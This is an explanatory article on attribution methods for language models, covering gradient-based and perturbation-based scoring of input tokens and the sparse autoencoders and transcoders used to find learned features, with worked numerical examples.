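# Attribution methods for language models, and whether the inputs they highlight agree with learned features

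## What do input attributions and dictionary features each describe?

Input attribution and dictionary learning are two ways of explaining why a language model produced a particular output. Input attribution scores each piece of the prompt by how much it influenced the output. Dictionary learning breaks the model's intermediate values into learned features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as legal language or an apostrophe. Together, the attribution might identify the words that mattered and the features might show how the model represented them, but whether they do depends on what each method measures.

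### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then keeps one running vector for each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to them.

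Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: at each position a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, gathers a weighted mix of what they hold, and writes the result into the current position. An MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector up to a larger size, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies it back down. If $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and one ignores a normalisation step, then

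$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each attention head and MLP layer only adds to the vector at a position, so the final vector is the original embedding plus all of their outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split a logit into direct contributions, one per component. By the middle layers, however, the vector no longer represents only the token at its position, because attention has added information from earlier positions, so a feature active at the seventh token may be active because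 of the second.

An explanation also needs a target, the single number it explains. One choice is the logit of the token the model produced. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits carry meaning, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains. The difference between the logits of two candidate tokens is therefore often a better target. For the prompt "The capital of France is", an example from Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, *Week 7*, both "capital" and "France" could plausibly score high if the target is the logit of "Paris". If the prompt and model stay the same but the target becomes the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", one would expect "capital" to lose most of its score, since it favours both cities, and "France" to keep its own.

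### One score per token

An input attribution is a function of the model *f*, the prompt *x* and the target *c*. It returns one score for each of the prompt's *n* tokens:

$$A(f, x, c) = (a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version, for any network with *N* numerical inputs and one chosen output. Language models need an extra step because each token enters as *d* numbers. A method that scores all *d* of them has to combine the scores into one, which can lose information. For instance, the length of the vector of scores is never negative, so it cannot show that a token lowered the output.

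An input's "influence" can mean its sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the input would change the output, or its contribution, which is how much the input's presence changed the output compared with its absence. These two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. One more dollar in $x_1$ adds 1.05 dollars to the final capital and one more in $x_2$ adds 10, so the next dollar should go into $x_2$. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and only 1,000 into $x_2$, the final capital would be 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 contributed by $x_1$ and 10,000 by $x_2$.

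For text, sensitivity describes what would happen if a token's embedding moved by a tiny amount, though there is usually no word at the new position. People who ask which words mattered generally want each word's contribution, which has to be measured against a baseline that represents the word's absence. There is no obvious baseline for words. Deleting the word shifts every later token by one place, and the alternatives are to replace it with a vector of zeros, an average embedding or another word. A score of 0.4 for "France" means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual choices across many kinds of model and concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

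Even a well-specified attribution identifies only which inputs matter, not the computations that link those inputs to the output, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. An attribution score is a prediction about what would happen if someone changed the prompt or the model, not proof that the input mattered. The attribution's faithfulness is the degree to which such predictions come true.

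### A function that is hard to explain

The investment model is easy to explain because what one investment earns does not depend on the other. A very small function is enough to spoil this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad \text{at the input } (1, 1).$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) includes a tiny network whose output stops rising once one of its two inputs is present. Similarly, a model might rate a film review as positive if it contains either "superb" or "excellent". Its output would be 0 with neither word, 1 with one of them, and still 1 with both.

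Together the two words account for the whole rise from 0 to 1, yet removing either one alone would not change the output. "Superb" therefore accounts for the whole rise if "excellent" is absent and none of it if "excellent" is present. A single score per word cannot express both. Ancona and colleagues argue that, for nonlinear models in general, one score per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture how inputs interact. The example is less artificial than it looks, because ordinary prose often repeats itself.

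### Why neurons are the wrong unit

A neuron is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP. Many neurons in a model do not correspond to a single concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

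The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. Any further features have to overlap with the rest, so reading one of them picks up interference from others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, each with length 1. Projecting the stored vector onto a colour's direction, then replacing any negative result with zero, gives the reading for that colour.

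- If only red is present, red reads 1. Green and blue each come out at −½, which becomes 0, so the reading is perfect.
- If red and green are both present, each reads ½ when it should read 1.
- If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every colour reads 0.

The scheme works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) learned arrangements of this kind during training. When their input features were sparse enough, they stored more features than they had dimensions, despite the interference this caused.

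Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even without superposition. Some concepts also seem to occupy curved or multidimensional shapes, which no single direction captures.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

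If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from a language model. The language model itself usually stays as it was. Take a vector *h* with *d* entries, say from the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The encoder computes *m* feature activations from it, with *m* larger than *d*:

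$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and after training most entries of *z* are zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the entries that remain:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is column *j* of the decoder matrix. A dictionary feature is one entry in this list: a direction $d_j$, together with an activation $z_j$ at each token position. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$. Training minimises

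$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The squared term measures the error in the copy, the sum penalises activity, and λ sets the weight of the sum relative to the squared term. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but almost any small change leaves the count the same, as Barez and colleagues explain, so gradient descent couldn't use it to reduce the number of active features. Designers also usually fix each decoder column at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its columns to match. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present. Some newer designs avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations.

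An SAE for the three colours could have three features and no biases, with encoder rows and decoder columns that both equal the colour directions. Red alone gives *z* = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the original vector exactly. Red with green gives *z* = (½, ½, 0). The correct features are active, but the rebuilt vector is only half as long as the original, and the missing half is reconstruction error.

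Dictionaries used in practice are far larger. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. These dictionaries are 8 and 32 times the width of the model's residual stream.

Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix, which determines when it switches on, and a column in the decoder matrix, which determines what it adds to the rebuilt vector. The general form above lets the row and column differ, but in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made them identical, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to match the one that defines it.

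An SAE takes in a vector and returns a copy of it, so it describes a state of the model and leaves out how the model got there. A transcoder has the same form but a different job. It reads the input of an MLP layer and has to reproduce that layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\, h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}\, z + b_{\text{out}},$$

with a training loss that compares $\hat{h}^{\text{out}}$ with the true output $h^{\text{out}}$ and keeps the same kind of sparsity penalty. The practical gain comes when one traces causes. To find out what switched on an SAE feature in an MLP's output, one has to work back through the whole MLP, where thousands of neurons may take part. A transcoder feature reads the MLP's input directly, through one fixed set of weights.

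### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a direction and activations but not a name. Researchers usually name a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and looking for what they share. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a procedure from earlier work at OpenAI. A language model reads some of the passages and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other text. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score.

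The first five features in one of their dictionaries give a fair idea of the quality. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which makes it useless as a predictor. On average, dictionary features scored well above individual neurons and other decompositions in the early layers, but this advantage nearly disappeared by the final layer. The labels came from 2023 models, which were weaker than today's, so the scores may be out of date.

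A more lasting problem is that such labels leave out a feature's effect on the model's output. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined is active mostly on apostrophes, but not all of them. Other features cover those in words like "we'll" and "don't". When the researchers removed this feature from the residual stream, the logit that fell most was that of "s", the token that follows in possessives and in "let's". The label "an *s* comes next" would capture this better than the obvious "apostrophe", but a list of activating tokens does not supply it. Shu and colleagues describe methods that build labels from the vocabulary words whose logits a feature's direction raises most. They report recent evidence that these labels better explain what a model goes on to write. A feature can therefore have two accurate labels, one for what activates it and one for what it does, and the choice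 between them matters when comparing the feature with an attribution.

### Three links

Once features are included, attribution can measure three relations. Input attribution scores how much each token contributed to the output. Token-to-feature attribution scores how much each token contributed to a feature's activation. Feature-to-output attribution scores how much an active feature contributed to the output. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI combines all three in one graph by computing the direct effect of every input token, active transcoder feature and reconstruction error on each other feature and on the output logits. It builds on the 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a transcoder that spans several layers.

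For sensitivities, the chain rule ties the three links together. The residual stream at any one layer, taken across all positions, carries everything the prompt does to the output. With an SAE at that layer, the vector at position *t* is a sum of features, a constant and an error $e_t$, and so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{t,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{t,j}} \frac{\partial z_{t,j}}{\partial x_i} + \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} \frac{\partial e_t}{\partial x_i},$$

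where *f* now stands for the target, $x_i$ is the embedding of token *i*, and $z_{t,j}$ is the activation of feature *j* at position *t*. The left side is token to output. Each product in the first sum joins a token-to-feature link to a feature-to-output link, and the second sum is the part that runs through the reconstruction error. For tiny changes, then, the links have to fit, provided one counts every feature and the error as well.

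Contributions have no such guarantee. Removing a word is a large change that can switch features on or off, and the methods that estimate its effect use different baselines. Analysts also look at only the few highest-scoring tokens and the few strongest features, usually through their labels, rather than the full sum. The question of agreement is whether, under these conditions, the scores linking tokens to the output still fit the links from tokens to features and from features to the output.

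## How do gradient methods score input tokens?

A gradient method scores tokens by differentiating the target $f$ with respect to their embeddings. It computes these derivatives with backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, which starts from one number at the end of the network and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. Attribution starts from $f$ instead of the training error, and computes a derivative for every entry of every token's embedding rather than for every weight. One forward pass and one backward pass cover the whole prompt, whereas removing tokens one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each.

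### Saliency and gradient times input

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $g_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$ be the gradient there. The two simplest scores are

$$\text{saliency}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert, \qquad (\text{gradient} \times \text{input})_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{ik}\, x_{ik}.$$

Saliency came to language models from image classification, and it measures sensitivity.

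Gradient times input is meant to measure contribution instead. It extends the slope at the current embedding in a straight line back to zero, which estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding were zero. In the investment model, this recovers each investment's contribution exactly because the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey point out that for other models the scores need not add up to the output.

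### Saturation

Saliency and gradient times input both fail on the function with two interchangeable words, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. The output stops rising once the sum reaches 1, and at the input (1, 1) the sum is 2. A slight change to either input therefore leaves the output the same, so both gradients are zero. Both methods then give each word a score of zero, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 without the two words.

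Saturation occurs when the target has stopped responding to inputs that helped to produce it. It can happen even with a single input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2 but is already flat at 2. They argue that any acceptable method should satisfy sensitivity, which means that if an input and its baseline differ in a single variable and produce different outputs, that variable must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test because the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, even though the output differs from its value at the baseline $x = 0$.

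### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient all the way along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For entry $k$ of token $i$,

$$\text{IG}_{ik} = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha.$$

With the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the function equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 when $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and 0 when it is above, so each integral, and therefore each word's score, is 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which equals $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores always sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline, a property called completeness.

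A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points on the line, with one backward pass per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking the sum of the scores against the true difference in output. In the two-word example, only seven of 16 evenly spaced points ending at the input fall on the slope (counting the kink as flat), so each word scores about 0.44 and the total is 0.875. With 100 steps the total is 0.98.

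The baseline affects the scores more than the step count does. Suppose the baseline is (1, 0), the review with only "excellent" removed. The function is flat along the path, so both words score 0. Completeness still holds, because $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0$. These scores measure the effect of losing "excellent" when "superb" is still there, whereas the earlier ones measure the effect of losing both words.

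For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. They also want the baseline to carry no signal, and the target to be near zero there so that the scores divide up the output itself. But the zero vector is not a word, and the path to it passes through scaled-down embeddings that the model never saw in training. A mean embedding is the obvious alternative, but the factor $(x_{ik} - x'_{ik})$ then gives a low score to any word whose embedding is close to the mean, even if the model relies on that word. Expected gradients, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, averages the result over many baselines drawn from the data. This reduces the dependence on any single baseline, but the scores then reflect a comparison with typical inputs.

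The path is a choice too. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives the first word a score of 1 and the second 0, and this is just as complete. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a set of axioms:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Dummy: a variable that the function does not depend on scores zero.
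- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two variables that play identical roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, score the same.

Only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy the first three properties together with completeness. This result comes from the economics of cost sharing. Among single paths, only the straight line always respects symmetry. This is a good reason to choose the straight line over other paths, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use, and changing the baseline changed the score in the two-word example from 0.5 to 0.

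Integrated gradients can still reveal things a reader would miss. In a small model that classified questions by answer type, the method gave high scores to "how many" for questions with numeric answers, as expected. It also showed that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with gradients that jump about from one input to the next. It adds random noise to the embeddings many times and averages the gradients:

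$$\text{SG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \left[ \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Taking absolute values before averaging is also common, but the result is then no longer that gradient.

Noise helps with saturation only if it is large enough to move some samples out of the flat region. In the two-word example, this happens when the two noise terms sum to less than −1. With σ = 0.1 this practically never happens, and both scores stay at zero. With σ = 0.5 each score is about 0.08, and with σ = 1 it is about 0.24. The method needs no baseline, but σ plays much the same role and is harder to interpret. The scores also do not sum to any meaningful quantity.

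### Choosing the target

All of these methods explain whichever number the backward pass starts from, so the target can be a difference between two logits as easily as a single logit. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapts saliency to this case. With $q_t$ the logit of the actual next token and $q_f$ that of the alternative, called the foil, the score is

$$S^*_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} (q_t - q_f) \rVert_1,$$

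where the subscript 1 means the sum of absolute values. The subtraction has to come before the norm. If the gradients of the two logits are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a norm of 1 and subtracting the norms gives 0, which suggests that the token does not help to choose between the words. The norm of the difference is 2. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are linear in the target, so for them the order makes no difference.

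Answers of several tokens raise another question. A language model assigns a probability to a whole response $r$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \Pr(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log \Pr(r_t \mid p, r_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $r_{<t}$ the part of the response already written. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build a score without gradients on this quantity, but it also works as a gradient target. One backward pass then gives a single score per prompt token for the entire answer.

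The alternative is to use a separate target for each generated token, which takes one backward pass per token (or a full set of steps, with integrated gradients) and produces a grid of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation model and found that the German "und" depended mostly on "and" and "morgen" mostly on "morning", which a single total would have hidden. Earlier parts of the answer are also inputs to later ones, so some of the credit in the grid goes to words the model generated.

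Log-probabilities also saturate. The gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of token $c$'s logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all logits. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the two terms cancel. A token predicted with probability near 1 therefore adds almost nothing to the total, even if that prediction depended heavily on the prompt. Logit differences avoid this but require choosing a foil for every position.

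### From an embedding to a token

The usual ways to reduce a token's $d$ numbers to one score are a norm of the gradient, which ignores the embedding's own value, and the dot product with the embedding. Take three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Sum of absolute values | Squared length | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.25 | −2.5 |
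| B | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 3) | 3.1 | 9.01 | 0.4 |
| C | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

B scores highest and A lowest under either norm. Under the dot product, A has the largest effect, which is negative, and C has no effect because its two entries cancel. For integrated gradients, the natural choice is to sum the $d$ entries, which preserves the signs and completeness, whereas taking a norm loses both.

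*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the two reductions on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. The target is the logit difference between the singular and plural forms, and a method succeeds if one of its two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject. On BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the norm of the gradient succeeded 78% of the time and the dot product 29%, against 8% for random scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the norm succeeded 28% of the time and the dot product 37%, against 24% for random scores. Both methods use the same gradient, so the large gap on BERT comes entirely from the reduction. On Llama neither reduction is much better than chance, which points to a problem with the gradient itself.

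### What attention and normalisation do to gradients

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) traced the trouble to two components: attention heads and the normalisation layers that the residual-stream equations left out. Llama models use a kind called RMSNorm. Apart from a learned scale, it divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

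with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the vector leaves the output as it was. Along the direction of the vector itself, then, the function is flat, and gradient times input must sum to almost nothing.

For the vector (3, 4), the first output is 0.85. Gradient times input credits the first entry with +0.54 and the second with −0.54. These scores correctly describe sensitivity, since raising the second entry would enlarge the divisor and lower the first output. But they sum to zero, so they don't explain where the 0.85 came from. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of the output lost this way at 99% for a closely related layer with common settings. A transformer has a normalization layer before or after every attention and MLP block.

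Attention adds two more distortions. First, a head's output is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value (the content that the head moves). For a single product $ab$, gradient times input assigns $ab$ to each of $a$ and $b$, so the attributions total $2ab$. Second, the attention weights come from a softmax, which saturates, so the gradient can be close to zero even for a score that largely determines where the head attends. If one token's attention score is 5 and the only other token's is 0, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, but the derivative of the larger weight with respect to its own score is less than 0.007.

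### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first developed for image models in 2015, replaces the derivative with a rule for dividing up credit. The target's value becomes the relevance of the output, and each layer passes its relevance back to its own inputs. Ideally the total stays the same from layer to layer, which LRP's users call conservation. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the standard ε-rule is

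$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j.$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. For a nonlinear function with one input and one output, such as ReLU, the input receives the output's full relevance.

This does not cure saturation by itself, because the scores also depend on how relevance is assigned to constant terms, or biases. The two-word function can be written as a small network, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the outer bias. If that bias keeps its relevance, both words score 0, as they did with plain gradients. Achtibat and colleagues mention the option of dividing a bias's share equally among the layer's inputs. Doing this at both layers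 gives the ReLU a relevance of 1. The inner layer then assigns 1 to each word and −1 to its bias, and splitting that −1 between the words leaves each with 0.5.

For transformers, the normalisation layers can be fixed easily by treating the divisor as a constant, so that each entry keeps its own relevance. In the example above, the first entry gets the full 0.85 and the second gets nothing. *XAI for Transformers* introduced this rule as a heuristic, and Achtibat and colleagues later derived it by expanding the function around zero.

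The versions differ in how they handle attention. The 2022 method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so all relevance goes to the values. It can credit a token for the content a head copied from it, but not for influencing where the head attends. In "The capital of France is", a head might copy information from "France" because "capital" made a country relevant. The method would pass that head's relevance back only through the copied information, giving "capital" no credit for directing the head to "France".

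AttnLRP, the attention-aware version, lets relevance into the weights as well. It divides every product equally between its factors, which removes the double counting. For an attention output $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, where $j$ is the position being written, $i$ the position being read and $p$ the channel, the weight $A_{ji}$ receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp}),$$

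and the values receive the other half. The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. If $u_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R'_i$ the relevance that reached this weight, the rule is

$$R(u_i) = u_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big).$$

The relevance then passes to the queries and keys, the vectors whose match sets the attention score. Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax rule is ordinary gradient times input applied to one layer, and does not conserve relevance. A saturated softmax therefore still passes back almost no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input. They report that earlier attempts to force conservation at this step were numerically unstable.

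AttnLRP takes little compute because it can be implemented as a gradient calculation. Arras and colleagues rewrite a few operations so that their outputs stay the same but their derivatives follow the relevance rules. For instance, they split a product into two equal halves and have the software treat one as a constant. Multiplying the gradients from an ordinary backward pass by the embeddings then gives the relevance scores. On the models they timed, this ran 1.5 to 2 times faster than the original code. The same pass also gives a relevance score for every internal value, and later sections use gradients similarly to score dictionary features.

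*Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of the rules ignored the part of a transformer that encodes word order and so lost relevance there. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the elementary operations in a model's computation graph, so researchers should not have to write new ones for each architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies rules of this kind to models that take images as well as text.

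The main objection to LRP is that it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a pair of networks that compute the same function but receive different scores. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as invariant under its standard rules, but the counterexample means that this cannot hold in general. The violation is a defect for someone who only wants to know how outputs depend on inputs. It may be less of one for someone asking how a particular network reached its answer, since two networks with identical behaviour can produce that behaviour in different ways and could also have different dictionary features.

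### Grad-ELLM

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method for decoder-only models, which write text from left to right. It analyzes only the attention layers' outputs at the position that predicts the next token. In each layer, this output is a vector $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector at position $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its attention weight. The method works in four steps.

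1. It takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to each channel of this vector, $w_c = \partial l / \partial o_c$.
2. It scores each position by how far its share of the vector points in that direction, and replaces negative results with zero:
$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big).$$
3. It adds up the scores over a chosen number of layers and rescales them.
4. For longer answers, it repeats this for each generated token and combines the results.

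Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights with the raw attention scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which changes the token scores considerably. For example, raw scores of 5, 3 and 0 give softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, but rescaled weights of 1, 0.6 and 0. Huang and Chan rescale because softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens, and they want to credit similar tokens that the head passed over. The resulting map is smoother, but in this example it credits the second token with far more than the head took from it.

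Grad-ELLM also cannot show that a token counted against the output. It credits position $i$ with everything stored there, although by the middle layers much of that came from earlier tokens. Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then used to compare the methods. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over competitors run mostly on default settings.

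### Cost

Huang and Chan also timed several methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. The table lists the number of backward passes each method needs for one target, along with Huang and Chan's timings where available.

| Method | Backward passes | Can scores be negative? | What the scores sum to | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | No | Nothing in particular | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | Yes | The output, if the model is linear | 0.63 |
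| SmoothGrad | 1 per noisy copy | Yes, unless one takes absolute values | Nothing in particular | – |
| Integrated gradients | 1 per step | Yes | Target at the input minus target at the baseline | 6.45 (16 steps) |
| AttnLRP | 1 | Yes | The target, minus what biases and softmax absorb | – |
| Grad-ELLM | 1 | No | Nothing in particular | 0.32 |

Grad-ELLM's lead over saliency may be partly due to software, since the older methods ran through a general-purpose library. The gap between integrated gradients and the other methods is real, and it widens with long answers. The 16 steps used for integrated gradients are also fewer than its inventors recommend. Explaining each token of a 200-token response takes 200 backward passes with AttnLRP and 10,000 with integrated gradients at 50 steps.

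The older methods are still used in 2026, largely as baselines for new ones. AttnLRP has a maintained library, LXT, which supports Llama and many other models.

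## How do perturbation methods score input tokens?

A perturbation method removes part of the prompt, runs the model again and records how much the target changes. It needs no gradients, so it also works on models with private weights if the provider returns probabilities. However, each altered prompt requires another run of the model. The methods below differ mainly in which parts they remove together and how they turn the resulting outputs into scores.

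The parts can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $f(S)$ be the target when only the parts in $S$ remain.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each part in turn and records the drop:

$$a_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Scoring a prompt of $n$ parts by removing one part at a time takes $n + 1$ runs, one with the full prompt and one with each part removed. Each score is the measured effect of removing that part alone, so it is necessarily correct for that change.

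*AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that need less compute for long contexts. One runs a smaller model in place of the target model. Another scores paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. A third uses a small model to discard unpromising parts and the target model to score the rest. Scores from smaller substitute models match the target model's less closely.

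Redundant inputs are a bigger problem than the amount of computation. In the film review with "superb" and "excellent", removing either word alone changes nothing, so both score 0, as they did with plain gradients. If a long document stated its main finding twice, both statements would also score 0.

Leave-one-out overcounts when the output needs two inputs together. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it has two facts, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if that fact is present and 0 if it is removed. Removing either fact takes the output from 1 to 0, so each fact scores 1 and the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

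### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Start with an empty prompt, add the parts one at a time in some order, and record how much the target rises when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

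Two interchangeable words can be added in two orders. Whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word's average contribution, its Shapley value, is 0.5. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gave the same scores, but by raising both words together instead of averaging over orders. Shapley values sum to $f(N) - f(\varnothing)$. They are the only scores that also satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity, in the versions of those properties suited to parts that are either present or absent.

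The exact calculation requires the target for every subset of the $n$ words, which takes $2^n$ model runs, or 1,024 for ten words and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Permutation sampling instead averages over a random sample of orders, which takes about $n$ runs per order. In the two-word example, every order gives one word 1 and the other 0, so each word's average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05.

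KernelSHAP, from the 2017 work that introduced the name SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It samples subsets and fits a linear function of which parts are present, with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

on each subset. The weight is infinite for the empty and full prompts, so the fitted function has to match the model exactly there. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are the Shapley values. The same calculation works for any parts that one can switch off, including SAE features.

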